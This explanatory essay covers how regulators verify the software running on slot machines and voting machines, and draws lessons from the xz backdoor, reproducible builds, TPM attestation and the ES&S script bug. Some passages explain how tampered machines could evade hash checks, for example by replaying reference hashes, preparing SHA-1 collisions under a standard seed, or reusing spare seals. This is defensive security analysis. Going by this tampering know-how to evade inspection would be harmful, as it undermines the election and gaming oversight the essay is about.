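The backdoor in xz, a program many Linux systems use to compress and unpack files, worked without a rigged compiler. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, was investigating why remote logins on some Debian machines had become half a second slower, and traced the delay to malicious code in xz. The code let anyone with a particular key run commands on an affected machine. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent three years winning the trust of xz's maintainer and had gained the right to publish releases.

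The attacker split the backdoor into two parts. The malicious binary code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing xz. The instructions for extracting it were only in the release archive, a packaged copy of the source code that Jia Tan built and signed. Many Linux distributors compiled xz from this archive, so a programmer who read the repository saw slightly different source from what those distributors compiled.

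Independent rebuilds of xz from the release archive would all have produced the same backdoored binary, whereas a rebuild from the repository would have produced a clean binary that did not match. Malka proposes that NixOS, a Linux system based on Nix, build xz from both sources. It has to use the release archive at first because the tools for building xz from the repository depend on xz, but it could later compile xz from the repository and compare the results.

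Archives often legitimately contain manuals and generated scripts that the repository lacks. Comparing the two directly therefore means checking all these extra files, which Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, describes as hard and boring work. Josefsson suggests making the archives reproducible too, so that anyone can generate one from the repository and check that it is identical to the published archive. The PostgreSQL database project already does this.

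Assuming that the program normally builds reproducibly and the rebuilder is honest, these are the results for different kinds of tampering:

| What the attacker changes | Rebuild from the release archive | Rebuild from the repository |
|---|---|---|
| The binary, after compilation | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| The distributor's build computer | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| The release archive only, as with the xz trigger | Match | Mismatch |
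| The source code in the repository | Match | Match |
| The compiler that everyone uses | Match | Match |

If Jia Tan had also put the extraction instructions in the repository, both rebuilds would have matched, and only a careful reader could have found the backdoor. A trusted build has the same limit, because the laboratory's reviewers could also overlook malicious code disguised as test data.

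### Voting software that outsiders can rebuild

Outsiders can't rebuild a program without its source code, which makers of voting and slot machines usually keep secret. VotingWorks, a non-profit American maker of voting machines, publishes its build scripts. Its *Hash/Checksum Verification of Dependencies* describes how the scripts fix the version of each tool and check it against a known hash or signature. The company also keeps its own copy of the Debian packages it uses, which reduces the risk that one will disappear. An outsider can therefore set up nearly the same build environment, but isn't guaranteed to get the same binary. *Kettle* (2026), a paper on proving how software was built, says the same of the package manager Nix, because the compiler also has to behave the same way every time. It adds that a record of the right inputs does not prove that the builder was honest.

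A 2022 Swiss federal ordinance requires the source code of internet voting systems to be public. Swiss Post, whose system several cantons have used, publishes its code with build instructions. Outsiders can therefore compile a release and compare its hashes with those of the official version, instead of relying on a laboratory to confirm that the official binary came from the reviewed source.

An outsider still can't see which binary Swiss Post's servers are running. The Swiss system deals with this partly by checking the result instead of the software. Each voter receives a sheet of secret codes by post and compares them with the codes that appear on the screen after voting. If malware on the voter's computer changed the vote, the codes won't match. Auditors then use a separate program to check mathematical proofs that the servers handled and counted the encrypted votes correctly.

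## Checking the software of slot machines on the casino floor

A casino inspector can open a slot machine, remove the part that stores the program and read it on another device, which a voter cannot do with Swiss Post's servers. Slot machines started becoming computers in the 1980s, and criminals found ways to change their software without the casino or the regulator noticing. Toms's *Empowering Regulators with GAT* describes how manufacturers, laboratories and regulators responded by comparing the software on each machine with a reference hash. Casino regulators usually call this hash a signature, although it is not a digital signature.

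Inspectors may check a machine when it arrives, after it moves, after a large jackpot or at random. The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Analysis of Questioned Electronic Gaming Devices* also requires staff to disable a machine and test its program storage if they can't resolve a dispute about how it works. A check after a jackpot can catch a program that overpays a cheat, but it is unlikely to catch one that underpays everybody, because that program seldom produces a jackpot.

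### Removing the storage and reading it elsewhere

The external method goes roughly like this:

1. The inspector takes the machine out of service and turns off the power.
2. The inspector opens the locked compartment around the processor, breaks the seal and removes the memory chip, disc or flash card that holds the program.
3. A separate reader or laptop computes the program's hash.
4. The inspector compares the result with the laboratory's reference hash.
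5. The inspector puts the storage back, attaches a new seal and restarts the machine.

GLI, the gaming laboratory that Toms works for, supplies Kobetron readers and a program called Verify+ for the third step. Altered software can't influence the result because the machine is off while the reader works. But the casino loses income in the meantime, the inspector may damage the storage, and the machine may not restart properly.

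The method used to compute the hash matters too. In 2017 the National Indian Gaming Commission, the federal agency that oversees tribal casinos in the United States, trained tribal regulators with slides titled *System Verification*. The methods listed in the slides include SHA-256 but also CRC-16, a checksum for catching accidental errors. A CRC-16 has only 65,536 possible values, so a cheat could change a few unused bytes in an altered program until its checksum matched the approved one.

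After the inspector leaves, the seal is the only evidence that nobody has opened the compartment again. *Casino Gaming Regulation*, a 2010 audit by the Auditor General of Ontario, found that the province's regulator recorded the number on each seal but never audited its stock of seals. At one casino, three seals listed in the log as unused were missing from the vault. The inspector showed that they were on machines and that nobody had logged their use. A thief with a spare seal could open a machine, change the program and reseal the machine.

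Regulators also have to trust their inspectors. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, who tested slot machines for the Nevada Gaming Control Board, rigged some of them to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular order.

### Asking the machine to hash itself

The Game Authentication Terminal protocol, or GAT, lets an inspector skip most of these steps. It comes from the Gaming Standards Association, an industry body whose members include GLI, most manufacturers and some regulators. The inspector connects a laptop to the slot machine with a cable and requests a hash, and the machine's own processor computes it.

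Missouri has required GAT on new designs since 30 November 2011. *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication*, in the Missouri Code of State Regulations, requires the port to be inside the locked cabinet but outside the compartment that protects the processor. The check must not require a restart or take longer than 20 minutes. The machine must keep the result until the next request or a loss of power, so an inspector can start the check, unplug the laptop and come back later.

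Overlapping the checks saves a lot of time on a row of machines. If ten machines each need the full 20 minutes, checking them one after another takes three hours and 20 minutes. If the inspector starts a new check every two minutes, the last one finishes after 38 minutes.

| | External reading | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| What computes the hash | A separate reader or laptop | The slot machine |
| Power | Off | On |
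| Processor compartment | Opened and resealed | Stays shut |
| Risk of damaging the storage | Some | None from handling |
| Several machines at once | Only with several readers | Yes |
| Machines without a GAT port | Yes | No |

Most of GAT's cost comes at the start. A regulator needs laptops, cables and training. It may also have to change its rules, because a hash that the machine itself computes does not count as third-party verification. Replacing older machines can take years. Missouri exempted existing designs that had no communication port.

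Altered software could report a false hash, and Toms recommends using GAT alongside external checks, not instead of them. The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Required Audits and Inspections* similarly allows both kinds of check at terminals for betting on past horse races. The testing laboratory's software may be built into the terminal or connect through a port, or the laboratory may require someone to remove the terminal's storage.

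### Choosing a new key for each inspection

The reference hash of a program is always the same, so a cheat could store it in an altered machine and have the machine display it whenever an inspector asks. An inspector can prevent this by sending a new random key with each request. Gaming regulators often call the key a seed. The machine has to include it in the calculation, normally with a method called HMAC, short for hash-based message authentication code. With SHA-1, an older hash method whose output is 160 bits long, the calculation has three steps:

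1. Add zeros to the key until it is 64 bytes long.
2. Combine the padded key with a fixed pattern, put the result in front of the program file and compute the SHA-1 hash of the whole.
3. Combine the padded key with a second fixed pattern, put the result in front of the hash from step 2 and compute the SHA-1 hash again.

In symbols, HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m)), where m is the program, K is the padded key, H is SHA-1, and ipad and opad are fixed patterns. ⊕ means combining two values bit by bit, and ‖ means joining them end to end.

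The answer is different for every key, and a 20-byte key has 2<sup>160</sup> possible values, so nobody can store all the answers in advance. The machine needs the approved program to compute the right answer, though a cheat could leave a clean copy on the machine to do this. The key must be unpredictable, but it doesn't have to stay secret after the inspector sends it.

The inspector needs the correct answer for the same key, and the Kansas Racing and Gaming Commission's *Central computer system; software validation* allows two ways to get it. The state's central computer can store a copy of each approved game and calculate the answer itself, or it can store a table of at least five answers for each game, computed from random seeds and replaced every day. Someone who stole the table could use it to answer correctly only until it was next replaced.

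Kansas runs this check when a machine enrols in the central system. If the machine fails, it can't go into play unless someone intervenes manually at the central system. The rule does not require repeating the check, so it offers no protection if someone swaps the program a week later.

Missouri requires HMAC with SHA-1 but does not specify who chooses the key. In practice, the key may seldom change. Toms tells regulators to find out whether they are in "one of the rare jurisdictions" that require a non-standard seed and, if so, to discuss the extra time and cost with GLI. This suggests that most jurisdictions use one standard seed. A given program would then have the same correct result at every inspection, and a cheat could store that result as easily as an ordinary hash.

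### Nevada's 2026 rules

Nevada amended its Technical Standard 1 on 26 February 2026, and the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Adoption of Technical Standard 1* (2026) put the new version into force on 13 March. Under the standard, a slot machine must check its software whenever it powers up, the game resets or someone opens the door. It hashes all its control programs, data and graphics before loading them and compares the results with stored values. If a control program fails this check, the machine must not run it and must stay out of play until staff intervene.

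The machine must also search its rewritable storage for programs or data that shouldn't be there, and stop play if it finds any. Hashing only the approved files would miss such additions.

Inspectors can request a hash at any time. The machine must support SHA-1, HMAC with SHA-1, and GAT version 3.5 or higher, and must list control programs under the names the regulator approved. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) defines a control program as software that affects whether a wager wins or loses. The definition covers random number generation, payment, accounting and the checking software. It excludes graphics and sound used purely for entertainment, and changing those does not count as modifying the machine. An inspector who hashes only the control programs can therefore avoid a dispute like the one in Texas over a copyright picture.

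Some Nevada games run partly on a central server. The server must check its own control programs at least once every 24 hours, block any that fail and keep the results for 90 days. Nobody may get full administrator access to the server without a second person taking part.

For these daily checks, the server may compare the programs bit for bit with approved copies, or compare their hashes with stored ones. The manufacturer must encrypt the stored hashes with a key of at least 512 bits, a minimum that is far too short for RSA, a widely used encryption method. Researchers broke a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, and anyone who broke the manufacturer's key could forge the stored hash for an altered program.

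The server authenticates each software file before sending it to a slot machine, and the machine authenticates it again before using it. The server must also be able to order a new check later and disable a machine that fails. If software comes from outside the casino's gaming network, the system must store it separately and authenticate it before unpacking it, because a malicious file can exploit the program that unpacks it. A machine normally has to be idle for 30 seconds, with no credits on it, before it may change its active software.

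In January, the Nevada Gaming Control Board (2026) published a draft that shows what the new standard removed. The old standard required manufacturers to keep the software that responds to an inspector's request on a read-only chip, which nobody could alter while it was in the machine. It also set a 20-minute limit and required the machine to accept a key chosen by the user. The new text still requires HMAC but no longer specifies who chooses the key. The minimum length of the self-check hash rose from 128 to 160 bits, which rules out MD5 but not SHA-1.

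### What SHA-1's weaknesses threaten

In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published the first SHA-1 collision, a pair of PDF files with the same hash. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a more dangerous kind. They chose two different beginnings, then computed extra data for each that made the hashes equal, at a cost of about $75,000.

Neither method helps an outsider, who needs a different program with the same hash as the approved one (a second preimage). Nobody has found a practical way to compute one for SHA-1.

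The manufacturer, or a dishonest programmer who works there, needs only a collision, and could use the 2020 method to prepare an honest program and a crooked one with the same hash. The laboratory would not detect this by compiling the source code it received, because that code does produce the honest program. The honest program would have to contain a block of random-looking data, but a programmer could hide that in a picture or a sound file. A company that sells thousands of machines could afford the $75,000 this costs, though it would be risking its licence.

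HMAC with a new key defeats this attack as well. SHA-1 works through a file in 64-byte blocks and carries an internal state from each block to the next, so the attacker has to compute a collision for a particular state. HMAC puts the key in front of the file, so a new key changes the state and the two programs almost certainly produce different results. But with a standard seed, the manufacturer knows the state in advance and can prepare the two programs for it.

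Regulators could avoid the problem more simply by using SHA-256, which an external reader can already use on today's machines. Missouri commits in its rule to keep re-evaluating its hash methods, but the rule still specified SHA-1 in December 2024. Nevada kept SHA-1 in 2026, perhaps so that existing machines and inspection tools would still work. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Revisions to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), dated September, cover ten other standards but not this one.

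### How often inspectors check and what they find

Regulators publish little about how many machines they check or how many fail. One of the few figures comes from California, which inspected machines at seven tribal casinos in 2007. Casino Enterprise Management's *Native American Gaming News, May 2008* (2008) reported that only 60 percent passed. *California inspects slots at tribal casinos* (2008) reported that the other 40 percent were running obsolete software, which the state's gambling commission argued could shortchange gamblers, the tribes and the state.

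Some of the old versions had known faults. The worst could make a machine add up credits incorrectly or miscalculate a progressive jackpot, which grows as people play. Several tribes replied that casinos normally leave old software in place until a routine upgrade, and that they couldn't keep up with every new release. GLI said that casinos should no longer install obsolete software, but that such software did not threaten players or the house. California did not order the tribes to replace it.

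The 40 percent is therefore evidence of slow updating, not tampering. To tell the two apart, inspectors need the reference hashes of older versions, as in the ExpressVote dispute, and a record of which versions the regulator has withdrawn. GLI's tools can report whether a version is obsolete or revoked if the inspector has updated them from the laboratory's database.

Ontario's 2010 audit reported that inspectors aimed to examine all of the province's roughly 24,000 slot machines at least once a year. The auditors looked at four casinos and slot halls. Inspectors had examined every machine at one, about 95 percent at two and less than 80 percent at the fourth. The province's 32 inspectors carried out about 50,000 inspections a year, including those for new machines and breakdowns, or about six per inspector per working day.

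These inspections had found only minor defects, such as loose buttons and dead light bulbs. Inspectors at the casinos the auditors visited could not recall a jackpot from a machine that someone had tampered with. Two machines had displayed jackpots of $42 million when their real maximums were $40,000 and $300. A hardware fault caused at least one of these errors, and a hash check would not have found it. Tampering seems to have been rare in Ontario, or at least inspectors rarely detected it. The auditors suggested that the regulator reconsider whether it needed to inspect every machine each year.

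The regulator, the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO), now relies on a central system run by the Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation, which reports what software each machine is running. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Follow-Up on Value-for-Money Audit* (2022) recorded that AGCO would not resume unannounced inspections because it could monitor machines remotely. A separate audit by the Auditor General (2022) stated that AGCO did not inspect slot machines on site at all. AGCO does require that an independent device or program be able to check the software on slot machine servers.

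Remote monitoring gave AGCO data every month in 2020, whereas its inspectors had aimed to inspect each machine once a year. But it works only for connected machines, and casinos reported 686 unconnected ones in 2020.

The second 2022 audit also found 250 machines that had paid back less than the required 85 percent after more than 100,000 games. Either altered software or chance could cause this. If the standard deviation of the payout on a $1 bet is $10, the average payout over 100,000 games has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A machine correctly set to 91 percent would then pay back less than 85 percent about 3 percent of the time. A hash check could show whether those 250 machines had the approved program, and reading the payback setting would show whether the casino had chosen a permitted percentage.

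In one report from July 2022, the lottery corporation listed 638 incidents of machines going offline. In 173 of them, record-keeping software had failed and the machine had shut itself down, as it should. For the other 465, the corporation recorded only a communication failure or no response. AGCO considered these low risk and decided not to inspect the machines. Someone who had altered a machine to cheat might also disconnect it, and AGCO would see the same entry as it would for a loose cable.

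## Why a machine's report about itself can be false

An inspector who uses GAT relies on the slot machine to compute its own hash, and many voting machines can display or export theirs in the same way. The objection runs as follows:

1. Software on the machine computes the hash that the inspector reads.
2. Someone who can replace the machine's program can usually replace that software too.
3. The replacement can display any value, including the reference hash, which isn't secret.
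4. So a machine with an altered program can give the correct answer.
5. So a correct answer doesn't prove that the program is correct.

*Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, by Appel and Greenhalgh, argues that an altered voting machine can report the hash of the certified software. It says election security experts have never relied much on hash checks for this reason, and it quotes a federal requirement that officials should be able to verify a voting system without using software installed on it. Using a fresh HMAC key for each inspection doesn't help if the altered machine keeps a clean copy of the program, because the machine can compute the expected result from that copy.

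The argument is valid, but it applies only when the hash matches and the concern is deliberate tampering. A mismatch is still good evidence that something is wrong, since an attacker has no reason to make the machine display a wrong hash. A match is also fairly good evidence that no one loaded the wrong version by mistake, because a technician who did so wouldn't normally alter the hashing software as well.

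The second premise is the most open to dispute, and it is truer of some machines than others. Nevada's old rule about read-only chips, for example, made the premise harder to satisfy.

### GLI's reply

GLI's Thorsten Toms writes in the laboratory's guide to GAT that some regulators ask whether a competent hacker could program a slot machine to return the correct hashes. He replies that the hashing code is part of the installed software, which was checked externally before installation. Regulators can also require an external check whenever a machine goes out of service.

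The external check before installation would catch a supplier that shipped a rigged hashing tool in place of the certified one. But the hacker in the regulators' question changes the software after installation, and Toms gives no reason to think that the hacker couldn't change the hashing code along with the game.

The possibility of later external checks is a better answer, but it protects only the machines that inspectors open. If a casino adopts GAT to avoid opening machines, and takes them out of service only when they break down, an altered machine that works well could go years without an external check.

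### The hash display on the ImageCast X

In 2022 the US government listed a self-reported hash as a security flaw in the ImageCast X, a touchscreen voting machine from Dominion Voting Systems that could display the hash of its own application. J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Drew Springall of Auburn University reported nine flaws in one version of the machine to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

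CISA's *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* warns that the machine's hash display relies on "self-attestation mechanisms", which an attacker could exploit to disguise malicious applications. NIST's *CVE-2022-1740* (2022), the entry for this flaw in the National Vulnerability Database, places it in a class of defects that let someone alter the data a device reports about itself.

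The same flaw affected the features for exporting the application and the audit log. An official who distrusted the screen might export the application and hash it on a laptop, but the machine's own software makes the copy and could supply a clean one. To avoid the problem, the official has to read the machine's storage directly.

Another of the nine flaws supports the second premise. The machine did not check an application's digital signature against a trusted certificate, so an attacker could install malicious software and possibly spread it to other machines on removable media. The attacker would have needed physical access to a machine, access to the county's election management system, or a chance to alter files before they reached the machine. CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election. Dominion told CISA that later versions fixed them, and recommended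 a supplemental method of checking hashes.

### Four checks on Hart's Verity Vanguard

Texas law requires hash checks of voting machines. In September 2025, the state's examiners spent three days reviewing the Verity Vanguard 1.0, a new system from the Texas company Hart InterCivic. One examiner, the Princeton University computer scientist Andrew Appel, compared what each available check could detect in his report, *Examination Report on the Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System* (2025).

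A Vanguard polling-place machine keeps almost all its software on a removable memory card behind a cover and a seal. One section of the card holds the application, which counts votes or prints ballots. Other sections hold the operating system and the files that start it. The BIOS, the first software to run when the machine powers up, is on a separate chip on the circuit board.

Hart offers two ways to check the application. An official can run the System Validation Tool from a menu on the machine. The tool hashes the application and writes the result to a USB drive. The tool is in the same section of the card as the application, so an attacker who can alter one can alter the other. The official can also remove the card and hash the application on a separate Linux computer.

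Neither method covers the operating system. An attacker could leave the application untouched and change the operating system to interfere with the application while it runs. Appel therefore explained to state officials how to extend the manual method to the other fixed sections of the card.

This extension can't use a single reference hash because each machine encrypts its operating system with its own key, which gives identical copies different hashes. A county would have to record each machine's hash at installation and compare later hashes with it. A match would show that the operating system hadn't changed since installation. To know that Hart had installed the right one, someone would also have to compare the unencrypted installation files with the Election Assistance Commission's reference hashes.

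The machine also checks itself whenever it starts. A feature of its Intel processor confirms that Hart signed the BIOS. The BIOS then compares the operating system with its state at the last start, and the operating system does the same for the application. The four checks compare like this:

| What happens to the machine | Built-in tool | Manual hash of the application | Manual hash of the operating system | Check at start-up |
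|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technician installs the wrong application version | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| An attacker alters the application | Unreliable | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it if the BIOS and operating system are sound |
| An attacker alters the operating system on the card | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it if the BIOS is sound |
| An attacker alters the BIOS | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if the new BIOS lacks Hart's signature |

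Officials need to compare the application with the reference hash, by one method or the other, because the start-up check compares the software with what was there last time, not with the certified version. The check would probably accept an uncertified version that Hart's own technicians had installed. Appel doubts that manually hashing the application adds much, because the start-up check already covers the application if the BIOS and operating system are sound, and an attacker who controls both can change votes without changing the application. This is a good argument about attackers, but it doesn't cover the installation of a wrong version.

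The examiners also had to take Hart's description of the start-up check largely on trust. They had no time to read the source code and could not open the machines. Appel notes that a bug in Hart's implementation could make the check meaningless. Manual hashing avoids that risk but takes more work, breaks the seal and exposes the card to damage or tampering. Appel left the choice of methods to the state and advised it to pick the machines at random.

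Hart InterCivic has since announced that Texas certified the system. The company's *Verity Vanguard 1.1 Implementation Statement* (2026) covers the next version, in which election office workstations still offer hash validation from their own settings menu.

### Timing the answer

Some researchers have tried to make self-reports trustworthy without opening the machine or adding hardware, by measuring how long the answer takes. In 2004 Arvind Seshadri and colleagues published SWATT, a method for small devices with simple processors. The inspector sends a random number, which determines the order the device must read its memory in while computing a checksum. Altered software can still get the right answer by using a clean copy of the original, but before each read it must check whether to use the copy. Seshadri and colleagues estimated that these checks would slow the answer by about 13 percent.

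The device reads its memory in random order, so it returns to some bytes before it has reached others. With 16,384 bytes of memory, it needs about 168,000 reads on average to cover every byte. Over that many reads, the tiny delays add up to one the inspector can measure.

In 2005 the same group adapted the idea to ordinary PCs in a system called Pioneer. Pioneer is also designed to guarantee that the program the inspector has just checked is the one that runs next.

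Both methods depend on demanding assumptions. The inspector has to know the device's exact processor and speed. The checksum code has to be as fast as possible, since an attacker who finds a faster version can use the saved time to hide the extra work. And the device must not be able to get the answer from a faster computer. In 2004, Umesh Shankar, Monica Chew and J. D. Tygar published attacks on an earlier timing scheme. In 2009, Claude Castelluccia and colleagues demonstrated attacks on several schemes for small wireless sensors, though two of SWATT's designers disputed their results.

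A timed checksum works better on a voting machine without a network connection than on most devices, because another computer can't easily help the machine compute the answer. But Hart, for example, supports two workstation models with different processors and disks, and each would need its own time limit. It is also hard to prove that no faster checksum code exists. Timing is therefore weaker evidence than reading the storage directly, and election officials would have little reason to prefer it on a machine they can open.

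### What secure boot and a security chip add

Hardware can make the second premise false by protecting the first step of the check, so that replacing the program doesn't change it. With secure boot, the machine starts from code that is hard to change, and each piece of software checks the digital signature on the next before running it. If a signature is missing or wrong, the machine doesn't start.

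Secure boot shows that software is authorised, but not which version it is. An old version with a known fault may still have a valid signature. Hart deals with this for the BIOS by also checking that its version matches the one at the last start.

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security chip that can help establish identity. It has registers that record the hashes of the software as the machine starts. Software can't write a chosen value into these registers. It can only extend them, using this formula:

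new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next piece of software)

H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values, as in the HMAC formula. The BIOS hashes the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and extends the register with that hash before running the bootloader. The bootloader then does the same for the operating system. An altered operating system's hash is therefore recorded in the register before that system runs. The altered system can add further hashes, but it has no practical way to reach the value that a clean system would have produced.

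The TPM also holds a private key that never leaves the chip, and it can sign the register values with this key to produce an attestation. The inspector sends a fresh random number, called a challenge, which the TPM includes in what it signs, so replaying an earlier attestation will fail. Altered software can't forge a new one because it doesn't have the key.

Some component still has to take the first measurement, and the TPM cannot check whether that measurement is correct. If a compromised BIOS sends the TPM the hash of a clean bootloader and then runs a different one, the TPM will sign the false record. The component that takes the first measurement is part of the root of trust, and every later check depends on that component reporting correctly.

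### VotingWorks's signed QR code

VotingWorks, the non-profit voting machine maker, uses a TPM to produce a report that an official can scan as a QR code. The company's VxSuite 4.0 went through federal testing at SLI Compliance, a division of GLI. Bickley's *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (2026) records 55 test cases on system integrity, including checks that disallowed software triggers a clear error message. The Election Assistance Commission accepted the laboratory's report on 27 August, according to its *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026).

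VotingWorks' *System Integrity* explains how the machine protects its software. The programs are in a read-only section of the drive. A Linux feature called dm-verity divides this section into blocks and hashes each one, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on until a single root hash remains. A change to any block would change the root hash. VotingWorks signs the root hash together with the bootloader and the core of the operating system, and secure boot accepts only a signed bundle. The TPM lets the machine use its private key only if the registers show the expected BIOS, secure boot keys and bundle.

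The QR code contains the following parts, which VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation* lists:

| Part | What it contains | How an official can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | A fixed label for this type of message | Lets the checking program recognise the message |
| System hash | The hash of the machine's software | Compare it with the reference hash |
| Software version | The version number | Compare it with the certified version number |
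| Election ID | An identifier for the election on the machine | Make sure the machine has the right election |
| Timestamp | The date and time on the machine's clock | Reject an old code |
| Signature | A value the TPM makes from all the parts above | Detect any change to them |
| Machine certificate | The machine's public key and ID, with VotingWorks's signature | Link the code to a particular machine |

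The official uses VotingWorks's website to scan the code. The site checks the machine certificate against the company's root certificate, then uses the public key in the machine certificate to check the TPM's signature. If both signatures are valid, the site displays a success message with the contents of the code. VotingWorks concludes that the software is authentic, since the TPM would otherwise have refused to sign.

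The system hash in the code is still a self-report, because the machine's software writes it into the message before the TPM signs it. The hash is credible only because the TPM ties the key to the software that started the machine. VotingWorks suggests comparing the code's contents with what the machine displays, but the same software controls the display. An official would learn more by comparing the system hash with the laboratory's reference hash.

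The QR code also lacks a fresh challenge. Its timestamp makes an old code harder to reuse, but the time comes from the machine's own clock, and the official has to notice if it is wrong. VotingWorks machines do use challenges for officials' smart cards, accepting a card only after it signs one. Adding a challenge to the QR code would be less convenient because the official would have to type a number into the machine before scanning.

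### Who holds the root key

A successful scan can be trusted only if the private key behind VotingWorks's root certificate stays secret, because anyone who has it can certify a fake machine. The company holds this key itself. According to VotingWorks's *Access Control*, the key is encrypted and available only to a few authorised engineers, who keep the passphrase separately. They certify each machine with an offline computer at a secure facility. The certificates last 100 years, so a stolen machine key would not expire during the machine's life.

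VotingWorks writes the software, controls the secure boot keys and runs the website that checks the codes. The system therefore protects well against outsiders and dishonest county employees, but much less well against VotingWorks or someone who has stolen its keys. If the company signed and installed a version that the laboratory had never examined, as Diebold installed uncertified software in California, the scan would still succeed. A county could discover this from the system hash, but only if the new software reported the hash correctly.

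VotingWorks publishes its code, so a state could write its own checking program instead of using the company's website. That program would still have to rely on the root key. A regulator that wanted more independence could hold the key itself, or require the test laboratory to also sign every approved version.

VotingWorks handles its machines' own keys better than Hart does. Each VotingWorks machine generates its key inside its TPM. Hart's machines share one set of keys for signing election results. Appel criticised this as falling short of best practice, because an attacker who extracted the keys from one machine could forge results for polling places across the county.

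### Between the check and the vote

A hash check can establish what was on a machine when the check was run, but voting may not begin until weeks later. The manual method on Hart's machines also creates an opportunity for a swap, because someone has to remove the card and put it back. Start-up checks shorten the gap to the hours since the machine was last switched on.

VotingWorks machines check each block of the drive's read-only section against stored hashes whenever Linux reads it, so they would detect a changed block at the next read, even during voting. But this check doesn't cover programs already in memory, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in a running program could change its behaviour without changing the drive. The TPM's registers would still hold the values from start-up, and the QR code would still pass. Restarting the machine would normally remove both the attacker's code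 and the evidence of the attack from memory.

Counties rely on seals during the weeks machines are in storage. Appel recommends that officials put the card into a Hart machine when they have reason to trust the card's contents, for instance after a hash check, then screw down the cover and attach a numbered seal. Before voting, a trained person should remove the clear plastic over the seal, pull on the cable and inspect both sides. Reading the number through the plastic isn't enough, because Appel knows of ways to remove this kind of seal and put it back.

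The inspector also needs a rule for broken seals. Appel thinks a county would be unlikely to stop using its machines and count every ballot by hand because of a broken seal. A rule requiring this would let anyone disrupt the election by cutting a few seals. A more practical rule would be to set aside the affected machine, hash its card again on a separate computer, and hand-count any paper ballots it had already scanned.

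## Hash checks of voting machines in practice

In August 2020, Brian Mechler, one of the Texas examiners in the ExpressVote dispute, was checking the software on the DS200, an ES&S scanner that counts paper ballots at polling places. The check uses two USB drives, one with the software copied from the scanner and the other with ES&S's checking scripts and a file of reference hashes. Mechler forgot to put the reference hashes on the second drive. The script printed an error because it could not find the file, but then reported that the scanner's software matched the reference hashes.

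Mechler (2020), in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*, traced the mistake to the way the script used diff, a standard program that compares two files. The diff program sends any differences it finds to one channel, called standard output, and error messages to another, called standard error. ES&S's script looked only at standard output and treated an empty result as a match:

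| Situation | Standard output | Exit status | ES&S's script |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hashes are identical | Empty | 0 | Match |
| The hashes differ | Lists the differences | 1 | No match |
| The reference file is missing | Empty | 2 | Match |

The exit status is a number that diff returns when it finishes. The script would have correctly failed if the programmers had tested that number or first checked that both files existed. Mechler found the same bug in the scripts for two larger scanners and for ES&S's touchscreen machines. Any county that skipped the same step would have recorded a successful check without comparing anything, unless someone noticed the error message above the success message.

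Mechler also found that, for the computers that prepare ballots and add up the results, ES&S instructed counties to hash the files right after installation, save these "golden" hashes and compare every later check with them. This method detects changes made after installation. But if a technician had installed an uncertified version, as Diebold's did in California, its hashes would have become the reference and every later check would have passed.

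The same method appeared again in 2024 in ES&S's documents for a newer system. Charles Pinney of the Texas Secretary of State's office wrote that Texas does not accept the method, though other states might, in a memo released with Hurley (2024), *ECO 1167 related to ES&S Voting System "ESS 6.3.0.0"*. Another Texas examiner found reference hashes on ES&S's own validation disc and objected that the vendor should not supply them. The examiner also noticed that the checking script was plain text, so someone could edit it to report no discrepancies, and suggested converting it to a binary. A binary would be harder to edit but also harder for a county to read. Hashing the script and comparing the result with a value from the state would protect it better.

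### Who runs the check

Texas also learned in 2020 that ES&S staff had been running hash checks for counties. Mechler called this "at best, a conflict of interest". The Secretary of State's office told the company that a check by the technician who installed the software could no longer keep the vendor honest.

ES&S denied it. A spokeswoman, Katina Granger, told Zetter that counties had always performed the hash checks themselves. She quoted a letter in which ES&S told Texas that its technicians install the software and run a "system readiness comparison" to confirm the version. ES&S then encourages the county to do a hash check. Granger did not explain how the technicians' comparison worked.

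A contract between ES&S and Collin County, Texas, makes the denial harder to accept. Under it, the county would lose its warranties unless ES&S employees carried out acceptance testing, the checks on newly delivered equipment, which in Texas include a hash check. The contract doesn't prove that ES&S technicians hashed anything, but it gave the county little reason to run the check itself.

The main explanation may be that the check was difficult. Jacob Stauffer, who assessed voting machine security for California for ten years, told Zetter that vendors often do hash checks because the procedure is too daunting for election officials. After the Texas findings, ES&S said it would reduce the number of steps.

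Mechler still recommended certifying the system, which had counted votes correctly in a mock election. He advised counties to run the checks themselves, with one person doing the work and a second watching, and warned that he would not recommend future ES&S releases unless the company substantially improved its procedure.

### The Government Accountability Office's warnings

In 2005 the Election Assistance Commission chose a software library at NIST, the federal standards institute, to store certified voting software, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, urged the commission to get states and counties to use it. The commission later decided not to use the library. GAO's *Elections* (2008) recommended that the commission set up another store of certified software and write procedures for evaluating the tools that manufacturers supply for comparing installed software with the certified version.

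The commission did neither. In September 2012 its certification director told GAO that it kept the certified software in a locked, fireproof safe and would send copies to officials who asked. It had received one request since the 2008 report. The director also said that test laboratories had to make sure each tool worked as its manufacturer intended. GAO replied that the laboratories had no standard tests for this, and closed the recommendation as not implemented.

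Eight years later, ES&S's faulty scripts came with a system the commission had certified. A laboratory could have found the bug by deleting one file and running the script again.

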